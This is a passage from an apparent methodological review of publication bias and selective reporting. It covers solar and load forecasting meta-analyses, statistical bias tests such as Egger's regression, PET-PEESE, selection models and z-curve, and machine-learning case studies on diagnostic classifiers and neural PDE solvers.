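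This slow decline could mean that most of the effect comes from choosing the season rather than individual days. The method could also produce it, because the algorithm fits straight lines between bends and would miss a sharp rise among a few one-day tests if that rise explained too little of the total variation. A regression with separate indicators for tests of a day, a week, a month and a season would show the shape of the decline more reliably.

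### The sign changes for day-ahead forecasts

Because the forecast horizon mattered so much in the spline model, Nguyen and Müsgens then fitted separate linear regressions for three horizon ranges. These adjust for climate zone, reference, model type, input data, length of training data, publication year and several other features. A negative coefficient on test length means that longer tests have lower skill scores, as we would expect if results were reported selectively.

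| Horizon | Skill scores | Points per extra day of testing | Standard error | Points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 2,116 | −0.011 | 0.002 | −4.0 |
| 1 to 6 hours | 1,555 | −0.008 | 0.003 | −2.9 |
| More than 6 hours | 1,016 | +0.018 | 0.003 | +6.6 |

For day-ahead forecasts the sign is reversed. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that reference forecasts perform worse at long horizons, and worse still over long test periods, which raises the skill score of any model compared with them. A persistence forecast for tomorrow fails whenever the weather changes overnight, which happens many times in a year but may not happen at all in a settled week.

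This explanation is reasonable, but it complicates a simple cherry-picking account. If all forecasters picked the test periods with the best skill scores, short tests should look better at every horizon. For day-ahead forecasts, either there is less selection or the changing quality of the reference outweighs it. If the reference can shift skill scores this much at one horizon, it may also affect the other two, in which case the negative coefficients don't measure selection alone.

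Together, the two studies suggest different explanations for different forecast horizons. In the first database, one-day tests had lower errors at every horizon that Nguyen and Müsgens compared. For day-ahead forecasts, short tests have both low errors and low skill scores, as steady weather would produce. For forecasts up to six hours ahead, their errors are also low but their skill scores are high, which is closer to the pattern of selection. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two databases contain different papers and the second includes forecasts of sunlight as well as power.

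Even the reversal depends on the method. In the spline model, test length has no effect beyond 345 minutes, while the linear regression on the same data shows a rise of 6.6 points per year. The linear regressions also do not adjust for entries coming from the same paper, and each paper contributes about 25 on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between those entries, as in the earlier calculation, the standard errors would be about 3.6 times as large, and none of the three coefficients would be clearly distinguishable from zero. With a correlation of 0.2, the coefficients for the shortest and longest horizons would remain significant, but the one for one to six hours would not.

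In an appendix, Nguyen and Müsgens give cherry-picking and greater uncertainty over a longer period as two possible reasons why longer tests show lower accuracy, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. They also found that skill scores still differ between climate zones, so dividing by the reference evidently had not made all sites equally difficult. For forecasts up to an hour ahead, scores were 8 points higher in snow climates than in warm temperate climates, and 20 points lower in polar climates.

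In their 2025 workshop abstract, Nguyen and Müsgens still describe cherry-picking as a risk rather than a finding. They reviewed 500 papers in full, from an initial pool of more than 2,000, to build a database of 5,823 results. They estimated the influence of 14 variables with the same combination of splines and linear regressions, and again found that the skill score does not fully correct for climate and geography. The abstract gives no new coefficients for test length, so it does not show whether the reversal for day-ahead forecasts persists in the larger database.

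### A similar study of electricity demand

If short tests generally encouraged selective reporting, other energy forecasts might show the same pattern. Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, collected errors from 59 studies, covering 421 models that forecast electricity demand up to a week ahead. They used only one metric, the mean absolute percentage error, so they avoided the pooling problem.

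Hopf and colleagues found almost no relation between the error and the amount of data. The number of days covered by the data explained 0.0% of the variation in errors, and the number of meters or households explained 0.8%. They call both effects statistically significant but very small.

This result is weak evidence for or against cherry-picking, because the meta-analysis's count of days combines training and test data. More training data should lower the error, while a longer test should make selection harder and raise the reported error, so the two effects could cancel out. A study with 460 days of data, the average in the sample, might have used anything from a week to several months for the test.

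Hopf and colleagues' main regressions are more careful than the solar ones in some respects. They give each study its own intercept, which removes whatever all the models in that study have in common, and they give more weight to studies with more data. But Hopf and colleagues tested the effect of data size with single-predictor regressions that had neither feature. These did not adjust even for whether a study forecast the demand of one household or of a whole power system, although errors were about 25 points higher for individual households and buildings.

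Adding study intercepts to the test of data size would not have solved the problem. If all models in a study use the same data, the intercept absorbs the effect of data size along with everything else about the study. The same would happen with test length in the solar databases. An analysis could instead leave out the intercepts and adjust the standard errors for correlation between entries from the same paper, or it could use papers that score the same model on both short and long tests.

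### A check with the persistence baseline

The first solar database would allow a more direct check with little extra work, because it records persistence forecasts as a separate type of model. Researchers have a reason to make their own model look good, but little reason to do the same for the persistence baseline it has to beat. If persistence errors are also much lower in one-day tests, the days were probably easy.

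The check would start with papers that report both persistence and a proposed model on the same test data. For each error metric and narrow range of horizons, one would calculate the ratio of errors in one-day tests to errors in longer tests, once for persistence and once for the proposed models. Ratios are more suitable than differences because persistence usually has larger errors.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the proposed models have an average error of 10% in long tests and 2.7% in one-day tests, and that persistence has an error of 14% in long tests. If the one-day tests just fell on easier days, the persistence error in them should be lower by about the same proportion, at 3.8%, or lower still because persistence does best in steady weather. If forecasters picked days on which their own models were lucky, the persistence error should stay near 14%. It might be higher, since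 a forecaster who wants an impressive margin has a reason to choose a day on which persistence fails. An error between 3.8% and 14% would suggest a mixture of easier days and cherry-picking.

*What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* compares one-day and longer tests by type of model, but it does not discuss persistence separately. The check may also be too weak to be useful. If only six or seven papers supply the one-day tests, perhaps two or three of them report a persistence forecast. The skill-score database covers many more papers, and each of its scores was calculated against a reference forecast, but it records only the score, so researchers would have to return to the original papers for the reference errors.

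A low persistence error would also not explain why the days were easy. Errors in both forecasts would fall whether a forecaster deliberately chose a cloudless day or the instruments happened to run during a settled week. Telling these cases apart would require the date of each test and the site's weather records. If one-day tests fell on unusually steady days far more often than expected for the local climate, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but forecasters might still have had practical reasons for choosing those days.

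## How do the standard publication-bias tests work, and what do they need?

Nguyen and Müsgens used the length of a test as a stand-in for its precision. The formal tests for publication bias, which come from medicine, psychology and economics, mostly start from each published result's estimate y and standard error s. In a drug trial, y might be the difference in recovery rates between patients who took the drug and those who did not. Dividing y by s gives the z-value, the distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96.

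Some methods test for a relation between y and s. Others use the distribution of z-values or p-values, especially near z = 1.96.

### A bar at 82%

Suppose that many developers score models whose true accuracy is 80%, and that they publish only scores above 82%. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard error s, the expected published score is

E(y | y > 82) = μ + s × λ(c), where c = (82 − μ)/s and λ(c) = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)).

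As before, φ is the bell curve and Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below c. The inverse Mills ratio λ is the average of the draws above c. With 50 test items, s is 5.66 percentage points, c is 0.354 and λ is 1.036, so the expected published score is 80 + 5.66 × 1.036, or 85.9%.

| Test items | Standard error | Scores above 82% | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|---|
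| 50 | 5.66 points | 36% | 85.9% |
| 500 | 1.79 points | 13% | 82.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.57 points | 0.02% | 82.1% |

The bell curve is an approximation. Scores on a 50-item test move in steps of 2 points, and the exact expected score is 86.4%. On a 5,000-item test, only about one score in 5,000 meets the threshold for publication, so very few results from tests that large would appear in print.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

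A funnel plot shows each estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision, usually 1/s, on the vertical axis. Precise results cluster at the top and imprecise ones scatter at the bottom, so an unselected literature forms a symmetrical upside-down funnel. In the example, the 82% bar cuts off the left side. The published scores sit close to 82.1% at the top and average 85.9% at the bottom, so the bottom of the funnel is shifted to the right.

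Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned this visual check into a regression:

y/s = a + b × (1/s) + error.

Multiplying through by s gives y = b + a × s, so a measures how much the estimate changes with the standard error and should be zero if the funnel is symmetrical. A weighted line through the three expected scores in the example has a slope of about 0.69, so the expected published score rises by about 0.69 points for each extra point of standard error.

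Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, quote a rule of thumb that selection is "little to modest" when the size of a is below 1, substantial between 1 and 2, and severe above 2. The example is mild by that rule, even though developers withheld 64% of the 50-item scores and nearly all of the 5,000-item scores. The slope measures how unevenly selection has shifted the results, so it is a poor guide to how many are missing.

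To see whether asymmetry predicts misleading conclusions, Egger and colleagues compared eight medical meta-analyses, each with a single large trial of the same treatment. Four agreed with the large trial and four were too favourable. The regression detected asymmetry in three of the four that were too favourable and in none of the others. This is encouraging, but eight pairs are very few. Egger and colleagues also found asymmetry in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading medical journals and in 13% of 38 reviews from the Cochrane database.

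The regression needs standard errors that differ widely, because the slope can't be estimated from tests of equal length. The studies should also estimate a common quantity, or at least quantities that are unrelated to the studies' precision. If small trials enrol sicker patients who benefit more from a drug, the funnel plot will be asymmetric even without selective reporting.

### Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study

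The same regression can serve as a correction. If imprecise studies exaggerate, one can extend the fitted line to a standard error of zero and read off what a perfectly precise study would report. This is the precision-effect test, or PET:

y = β₁ + β₀ × s + error,

where β₁ is the corrected estimate. A second version, PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), uses s² instead of s:

y = γ₁ + γ₀ × s² + error.

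Both give more weight to precise studies, in proportion to 1/s².

Stanley and Doucouliagos (2014), in *Meta-regression approximations to reduce publication selection bias*, derived these equations as approximations to the inverse Mills formula. They assumed that researchers publish only significant results, so an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × s. This threshold falls as precision rises. If the true effect is well above zero, a very precise study passes the threshold without needing a favourable sampling error, so selection does not affect its estimate. The curve of published estimates against s is therefore flat near s = 0 and bends upwards as s increases, much like a parabola.

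A straight line fits that curve badly, and its value at s = 0 is too low. In one simulated example by Stanley and Doucouliagos, it underestimated the true effect by 25%. But when the true effect is zero, the relation is straight. The usual procedure, PET-PEESE, therefore runs PET first and reports the PEESE estimate only if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero.

In the 82% example, the bar is the same however precise the test is. The next table compares this with a rule that developers publish only scores significantly above a 75% baseline. Under that rule, the bar is 75 + 1.96 × s, so it falls from 86.1% for 50 items to 76.1% for 5,000.

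| | Publish above 82% | Publish if significantly above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, 50 items | 85.9% | 89.0% |
| Expected score, 500 items | 82.9% | 80.6% |
| Expected score, 5,000 items | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| PET estimate | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| PEESE estimate | 82.1% | 79.9% |

The true accuracy is 80% in both columns. PEESE almost recovers it under the significance rule, but under the fixed bar its estimate matches the bar instead of the true accuracy. Extrapolation works only if selection fades as precision rises.

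### Modelling the selection itself

A selection model includes the publication rule in the calculation. For the fixed bar, the probability density of a published score yᵢ is

f(yᵢ) = φ((yᵢ − μ)/sᵢ) / (sᵢ × [1 − Φ((82 − μ)/sᵢ)]), for yᵢ > 82.

The numerator is the ordinary bell curve, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that a score is high enough to be published. Dividing by this probability corrects for the unpublished scores. Maximum likelihood then picks the value of μ that makes the published scores most probable. When all tests have the same length, this is the true accuracy whose predicted published average matches the observed average.

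| Candidate true accuracy | Predicted average, 50 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| 80% | 85.9% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| 82% | 86.5% | 83.4% | 82.5% |

An average published score of 85.9% on 50 items correctly gives an estimated true accuracy of 80%. But different true accuracies predict similar averages, so the correction needs a lot of data. With 100 published 50-item scores, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.0 points, compared with 0.6 points for 100 unselected scores. On 5,000 items, true accuracies of 78% and 80% predict nearly the same average, and the estimate depends on the exact shape of the bell curve's far tail.

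In most literatures some results below the bar do appear, and the true effects differ between studies. The model of Vevea and Hedges allows for both:

f(yᵢ) = w(pᵢ) × g(yᵢ) / ∫ w(p) g(y) dy.

Here g is a bell curve with mean μ and variance sᵢ² + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The weight w depends on the p-value and changes in steps. In the simplest version, significant results have a weight of 1 and all others share a single weight. A weight of 0.5 means that a non-significant result is half as likely to appear as a significant one. The analyst estimates μ, τ and the shared weight together, hence the name three-parameter selection model. Researchers have applied truncated regression, a related model, to the published accuracies of machine-learning classifiers.

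Haghnejad and Farahati explain that Andrews and Kasy showed that publication probabilities can be estimated from data without assuming a formula for their shape. One approach uses replications. If every published study is repeated at its original precision and there was no selection, a significant original with a non-significant replication should be as common as the reverse. If the first combination occurs 20 times and the second 5, non-significant originals were about a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones.

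Their other approach needs only the original studies. Without selection, the results of noisy studies should look like those of precise studies with extra noise added, so departures from this pattern reveal selection. Like Egger's regression, this approach fails if the true effects are related to the standard errors.

Step models need an estimate and a standard error for every result, an assumed distribution of true effects and a correctly placed threshold. They can work when all standard errors are equal, because they also use the gap in results at the threshold.

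### Bunching just past a threshold

The caliper test needs much less. It counts the results in a narrow band on either side of a known threshold. Without selection, the two counts should be about equal, because a p-value of 0.049 is about as likely as one of 0.051. If results were equally likely to fall on either side, a split as uneven as 30 just on the significant side and 12 just on the other would occur less than 1% of the time.

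The width of the band is difficult to choose. With 500-item benchmarks in the 80% example and bands of one percentage point, about 16% of scores fall between 81% and 82% and 8.5% between 82% and 83% even if developers publish everything, because the bell curve falls steeply there. If developers then withhold half of the scores below 82%, the two bands contain 7.8 and 8.5 scores per hundred benchmark runs, and the test would not detect the withholding. A much narrower band would avoid the problem but contain few scores.

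Bunching is also a poor guide to how much selection has distorted the average. It can result from p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) examined 455 estimates of how well nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) influence behaviour. The z-values appeared to bunch at 1.96, yet the paper found that p-hacking may have reduced the distortion from publication bias. The 82% example suggests why this is possible. If a developer pushes a 50-item score from 81% to just over 82%, it is still closer to the true 80% than the scores that pass 82% by luck, which average 85.9%.

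### More significant results than expected

The excess-significance test asks whether a literature has too many successes. If the true effect is μ, the chance that study i finds a significant positive result, its statistical power, is

powerᵢ = 1 − Φ(1.96 − μ/sᵢ).

Adding up the power of each study gives the expected number of significant results. Twenty studies with 40% power each should produce about 8, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If 15 of them report significant results, someone has probably withheld nonsignificant results or adjusted analyses.

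Nobody knows μ, so the original test takes it from the published average, which selection has already inflated, as Schimmack (2026) points out in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*. In the 82% example, we would expect 36% of 50-item scores to clear the bar if we knew the true accuracy. The precision-weighted average of one published score of each length is 82.2%, which would lead us to expect 52%, so the excess looks smaller than it is. A later version, the proportion of statistical significance test, lets the true effects vary by changing the formula to 1 − Φ((1.96sᵢ − μ)/√(sᵢ² + τ²)), but it still takes μ from the published results.

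P-curve and z-curve use the distribution of the significant results alone, not the published average. If there is no true effect and no p-hacking, p-values between 0 and 0.05 are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones fall below 0.01. If every study has 50% power, about 54% of them do. P-curve tests for this surplus of very small p-values, which suggests a real effect. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests p-hacking. But p-curve ignores non-significant results even when they are available, so it cannot test whether any are missing.

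Z-curve estimates how many studies it would have taken to produce the significant results. It models their z-values as a mixture of groups with different power. Among significant results from studies with a power of 20%, only about 15% have z-values above 3, compared with about 53% at a power of 80%. Z-curve uses the shape of the distribution to estimate the mix. Suppose half of 100 significant results come from each of these two groups. The first 50 would take about 250 studies and the other 50 about 62, so the expected discovery rate is 100 out of 312, or 32%.

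If the literature contains only 50 non-significant results beside those 100, its observed discovery rate is 67%. Schimmack converts the two rates into the weight of a selection model:

w = EDR × (1 − ODR) / (ODR × (1 − EDR)),

where EDR and ODR are the expected and observed discovery rates. This gives 0.24, so about three quarters of the non-significant results are missing. Z-curve can't tell whether researchers withheld them or p-hacked them into significance, since both create a surplus of z-values just above 1.96.

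None of these methods needs standard errors that vary, and z-curve doesn't need a common effect either. But they all need a significance test for every result. An accuracy of 85%, for example, has no z-value until someone specifies the value to test it against.

### Averaging over models

An analyst who can choose among all these methods can also choose the answer. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) fits many models and weights each by how well it predicts the data:

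P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model),

combined estimate = Σ P(model | data) × estimate from that model.

The original version averaged 12 models. The extended version averages 36, one for each combination of three assumptions: whether there is an effect, whether the true effects vary, and which of nine accounts of publication bias applies (no bias, PET, PEESE or one of six sets of steps).

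Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, compared some of these methods on simulated data. They generated 300 results with an average effect of 0.30, then removed each non-significant or negative result with a probability of one half. The remaining 182 results had an average effect of 0.36. Egger's regression did not detect the selection (p = 0.21). Under the three-parameter model, the data were 23 times as probable with selection as without it; under RoBMA, they were 6.5 times as probable. Both methods corrected the average to 0.31. The three-parameter model had an advantage because the simulation used exactly the kind of selection it assumes.

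The three-parameter model did worse on 37 real trials that tested whether telling people how they compare with others changes their behaviour. The original reviewers had run Egger's regression (p = 0.64) and judged publication bias unlikely. The three-parameter model, which has its step at significance, fitted worse than a model without any bias. But the number of results jumped at zero, as if researchers had withheld negative effects whether or not they were significant. With RoBMA, which includes models with a step at zero, the evidence favoured bias by a factor of 440 and the average effect fell from 0.17 to about zero. Bartoš and Schimmack note that even RoBMA did not fully fit the surplus of barely significant results, so this estimate may not be final.

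Averaging protects against choosing one wrong model, but not against a selection rule that none of the models includes. RoBMA's steps are at conventional p-values and at zero, so it has no step for a threshold such as "better than last year's record."

### Asymmetry without selective reporting

Egger and colleagues listed several reasons other than publication bias for an asymmetric funnel plot. Small trials may be less rigorous, treat patients at higher risk or deliver a treatment more intensively. Asymmetry can also result from the choice of effect measure or from chance. In a letter published under the same title, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) objected that the asymmetry was probably due to true heterogeneity, meaning real differences between the effects in different trials. Egger and colleagues had suggested something similar for one of their examples, hospital consultations by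 geriatric specialists, which may have been less thorough in the larger trials.

Later guidance largely accepted the objection. *Investigating and dealing with publication and other biases in meta-analysis* recommends funnel plots for examining small-study effects, the tendency of less precise studies to report better results, whatever the cause. It also advises against "corrected" estimates because they depend heavily on assumptions. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) warns against equating asymmetry with publication bias, as many users had done. According to *The case of the misleading funnel plot*, Egger and colleagues' article had more than 800 citations by the end of 2005, but many readers had apparently read only its title.

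To narrow down the cause, an analyst can add features of the studies to the regression, as Nguyen and Müsgens did for solar forecasts, or draw the significance thresholds on the funnel plot. Selective reporting is a likely cause if the gap in the funnel lies where results would be non-significant, but a gap among significant results probably has another cause. A sharp jump in the number of z-values at the threshold is better evidence of selective reporting, because real differences between studies should produce a smooth distribution.

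Percentages pose another problem because their standard error depends on the score itself. On a 50-item test, the formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives 6.2 points for a score of 74% but 4.9 points for a score of 86%. Above 50%, lucky scores therefore look more precise than unlucky ones, which makes the regression less likely to detect selective reporting.

Converting percentages into odds does not reliably help. *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (2022) notes that Egger-type tests on odds ratios mostly raise too many false alarms. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, a review of infection control, notes that methodologists disagree about whether to use funnel tests on simple proportions at all. Some advise against it because a proportion that is not compared with anything has no "positive" result for researchers to prefer.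 Others suggest using the study's size in place of its standard error.

### Varying effects and low power

Schimmack tested six methods in a simulation with 5,184 conditions, in which selection removed about 70% of the non-significant results. Some conditions had a sharp cut-off at significance, while in others the chance of publication rose gradually with a study's power. The table shows how often the two best methods detected the bias.

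| False positives among significant results | Studies | Selection model, sharp cut-off | Z-curve, sharp cut-off | Selection model, gradual | Z-curve, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 60% | 100 | 37% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 52% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

When there was no bias, both methods gave false positives in at most 10% of cases, so a positive result is some evidence of bias. But a negative result often does very little to rule bias out. For example, when only some of the effects were real and selection was gradual, the selection model detected massive bias about as rarely as it gave false positives.

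More data does not fix a selection model whose assumptions are wrong. In one simulated dataset with an average true effect of zero, a lopsided distribution of effects and gradual selection, the uncorrected average was 0.13. The step model estimated that non-significant results were more likely to appear than significant ones, and its correction raised the average to 0.17.

To deal with low power, Schimmack reports a range for the amount of bias instead of a verdict. Z-curve's 95% intervals contained the true amount 97% of the time, and the step model's only about half the time. The step model's figure rose to 94% when true effects varied little and the cut-off was sharp. For 862 published results on social priming (the idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour), the upper limit on the share of missing non-significant results was 49% with the step model and 86% with z-curve.

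Schimmack co-developed z-curve, and the simulation reuses a design that z-curve's developers built to check its intervals, so an independent comparison would be useful. Schimmack also left out Egger's regression, which needs sample sizes to vary across studies, whereas all studies within a condition of the simulation had the same sample size.

### When researchers can change the standard error

Most of these methods treat the standard error as a fact about the data, which is roughly true in a randomised trial. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (2025), Irsova, Bom and colleagues point out that in other research it depends on the researcher's choices. For example, someone who studies how teachers affect pupils' results has to decide whether to treat pupils, classes or schools as the independent units, and each choice gives a different standard error.

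Suppose a study finds an effect of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.5, so its z-value is 1.6. If the researcher finds a defensible calculation that lowers the standard error to 0.4, the z-value rises to 2.0 and the result becomes significant. The estimate is still 0.8, but its weight in a meta-analysis, 1/s² where s is the standard error, has grown by more than half. PET-PEESE is especially vulnerable because it uses s for both weighting and extrapolation. In simulations by Irsova and colleagues, enough spurious precision of this kind made the standard corrections, including selection models, less accurate than a plain average of the published results.

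Their remedy, the meta-analysis instrumental variable estimator (MAIVE), relies on sample size, which is harder to manipulate. It first predicts each squared standard error from the sample size N:

sᵢ² = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × (1/Nᵢ) + error.

MAIVE then uses the predicted values in PET-PEESE in place of the reported ones, normally without the weights. This substitution also helps when the standard error is calculated from the estimate itself, as it is for percentages. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) used MAIVE partly because the standard errors of standardised effect sizes also depend on the estimates.

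Irsova and colleagues checked MAIVE against large replications of psychology experiments. When sample size predicted the standard errors well enough, MAIVE came closer to the replication result than PET-PEESE in 75% of cases. In 239 meta-analyses, mainly from economics, it gave an estimate nearer zero 71% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effects, and a smaller estimate is not necessarily better. MAIVE needs a fairly large set of results, and it loses its advantage if researchers choose their sample sizes according to the effect they expect.

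### What each test needs

All the methods in the table also need either independent results or an adjustment for dependence between results from the same paper, a problem in the solar databases. Robust variance estimation, which Haghnejad and Farahati recommend for this problem, widens a regression's standard errors to account for how similar results within a study are. For other methods, an analyst can resample whole studies instead of single results, as Schimmack did with the priming data.

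| Method | Data for each result | Must standard errors vary? | Must results share a true value? | Must the threshold be known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel plot, Egger's regression | Estimate, standard error | Yes, widely | Yes, or differ in ways unrelated to precision | No |
| PET-PEESE | Estimate, standard error | Yes, with some very precise results | Same as Egger's regression | No, but selection must fade as precision rises |
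| MAIVE | Estimate, standard error, sample size | Yes, in step with sample size | Same as Egger's regression | Same as PET-PEESE |
| Step selection model | Estimate, standard error | No, but it helps | No, but their distribution must have the assumed shape | Yes |
| Andrews and Kasy, without replications | Estimate, standard error | Yes | No, but true values must be unrelated to precision | No, but it helps |
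| Caliper test | p-value or z-value | No | No | Yes, with many results close to it |
| Excess-significance test | Estimate, standard error | No | Yes in the original; later versions allow variation | Yes |
| P-curve | Significant p-values | No | Roughly, to estimate an effect size | Yes |
| Z-curve | z-values, ideally 300 or more significant ones | No | No | Yes |
| RoBMA | Estimate, standard error | No, but it helps | No, but their distribution must have the assumed shape | Yes, among the steps it includes |

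## What have such analyses found in machine-learning papers?

Most of these analyses find that machine-learning papers overstate how well their methods work, but selective reporting is only one of the reasons. Researchers may also overfit a model to its test set, adjusting it to suit those particular examples, or compare it with a baseline that any reasonable method would beat. New test data can expose overfitting, and a better baseline can expose an unfair comparison, but neither can reveal unpublished studies.

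The two most detailed analyses cover papers on diagnosing brain disorders and simulating fluids. No published study seems to have run a funnel, p-curve, z-curve or bunching test on the benchmark scores that developers report for their own language models.

### Accuracy that falls as studies grow

Many researchers have trained models to tell patients with a brain disorder from healthy people, using brain scans or recordings of speech. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) plots the accuracies that such studies report against their sample sizes. For Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, the larger studies report lower accuracy. In theory, accuracy should rise with sample size or level off, because the model has more examples to learn from.

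Saidi and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and publication bias. In their model, a study with n participants obtains the accuracy

y = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + noise.

- A is the accuracy that a typical model in the field would reach with unlimited data.
- αn^β is the shortfall from having limited data. Both α and β are negative, so the shortfall shrinks as n grows. Together with A, it forms the learning curve.
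- ζ/√n is the gain from overfitting to the test set, which is largest in small studies.
- The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = c₁/√n.

Researchers then publish the result only if it exceeds a bar γ, which falls as n rises because mediocre results are easier to publish when the study is large. The formula for the 82% bar in the previous section gives the expected published accuracy, with γ as the bar, σ as the standard error and the sum of the first three terms as the mean.

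The next table uses the values from one of Saidi and colleagues' simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c₁ = 0.50), with invented publication bars.

| Participants | Publication bar | Learning curve | With overfitting | Expected published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 87.4% |
| 100 | 78% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 77.3% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

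The learning curve rises by 12 points from the smallest study to the largest, while the published average falls by almost 9 points. Overfitting alone would not reverse the trend here, and the published average declines only when low results from small studies are missing.

### Telling overfitting from missing studies

Average accuracies do little to separate the two biases, since both biases shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The spread of the results is more informative, because in this model overfitting raises all results at a given sample size by the same amount, whereas a publication bar removes the low ones and narrows the spread. For the 20-participant studies in the table, the bar reduces the standard deviation from 11.2 points to 5.9.

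Saidi and colleagues therefore use a form of truncated regression that fits both the mean and the variance of the published accuracies at each sample size. They do not know the publication bar, so they estimate it from the lowest accuracy reported at neighbouring sample sizes. They then use an algorithm to search for the best-fitting values of A, α, β, ζ and c₁.

They tested the method on two kinds of simulated data. In the first, 100 imaginary research teams drew their results directly from the equation above, with sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. In the second, which was more realistic, 20 teams trained actual classifiers but chose the input features using the whole dataset before setting aside 30% of it for testing. This common mistake leaks information about the test data into the model. The simulation then discarded all accuracies below a fixed threshold. In both cases the estimated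 learning curve was close to the true one, which for the second simulation came from models trained without the mistake.

These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Both simulations used a sharp bar, as the method assumes, and the task did not become harder in either one as the studies grew. Real studies differ in their patients and scanners, which widens the spread of results and can hide the narrowing that reveals selection. When only a few papers have similar sample sizes, the lowest published accuracy may also be well above the real bar.

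A more basic limitation is that the fitting procedure requires α to lie between −2 and −0.5, so the estimated learning curve cannot be flat or falling. Small studies might recruit clear-cut cases from one hospital, while large ones include patients who are harder to diagnose. Accuracy would then fall with sample size even if every team published everything and nobody overfitted. Anyone using the method would still attribute the decline to overfitting and missing studies. Stuck and colleagues raised much the same objection to Egger's regression.

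### Estimated limits and later large studies

Saidi and colleagues applied the method to seven sets of published accuracies. For three of them, all based on brain scans, they compared the estimated limit A with the result of a large study published after the survey that supplied the data.

| Disorder | Estimated limit | 95% interval | Later study | Participants or scans | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
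| Alzheimer's disease | 88% | 84–96% | 91% | 85,721 | Yes |
| Schizophrenia | 73% | 70–81% | 80% | 1,100 | Yes, just |
| Autism | 87% | 80–93% | 75% | 1,026 | No |

The two successes are modest evidence, because the intervals are 11 and 12 points wide. The schizophrenia result is 7 points above the estimated limit and only 1 point below the top of the interval. A single study can exceed the limit without contradicting the model, since A describes the average model in a field and the study may have used a better one, but this also makes the comparison a weaker test.

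The autism result is 12 points below the estimate and 5 points below the lower end of the interval. It is also below the accuracy that the fitted learning curve predicts for a study of that size, so limited data does not explain the gap. Bad luck in testing does not explain it either, because the standard error would be about 1.4 points if the study tested each of its 1,026 participants once.

Saidi and colleagues suggest that the developers of the autism model could improve it further, which may be true but is a weak defence of the method. Saidi and colleagues chose large studies as a check because overfitting and publication bias should affect them least. If a result inside the interval supports the method, but a result below it only means that the large study used a poor model, hardly any low result could count against the method. It is equally plausible that the correction removed too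 little of the optimism in the autism literature, or that the larger study had a more varied and difficult set of participants. Saidi and colleagues do acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the real literatures and cannot know whether the large studies reached the best possible performance.

### Wins over weak baselines

In fluid mechanics, the main problem seems to be unfair comparison. Engineers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change in space and time. Conventional solvers can take a long time, so researchers train neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared such a network with a conventional solver on speed or the amount of computation required. The network did better in 76 articles and worse in 4, and the results were similar or mixed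 in the other 2.

McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claimed wins against two rules. The first is that the comparison should be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The second is that the conventional solver should be efficient for the equation being solved. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles broke at least one rule and that 2 more may have done so, which leaves 14 fair comparisons. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

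They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver beat the neural network in seven. One well-known article had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, but its conventional solver ran on a much finer grid than it needed to match the network's accuracy. Against a better solver on a coarser grid, the network was only 7 times faster. Another network had been 24 times faster than its original baseline but was about 10 times slower than a better one.

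McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Judging the baselines also took some expertise and discretion. They wrote to every article's authors and received 15 replies, which covered 23 of the articles. In six replies the authors disagreed with the assessment, and in seven they agreed. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

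A team that knows little about conventional solvers may choose a slow one in good faith and publish every result, so a weak baseline can occur without selective reporting. But three of the articles compared the network with a stronger baseline in the main text or appendix than in the abstract, which is harder to explain by lack of expertise. A funnel plot would not reliably detect either problem, because a weak baseline can exaggerate the network's advantage as much in a large, precise study as in a small one.

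### Earlier collections of published scores

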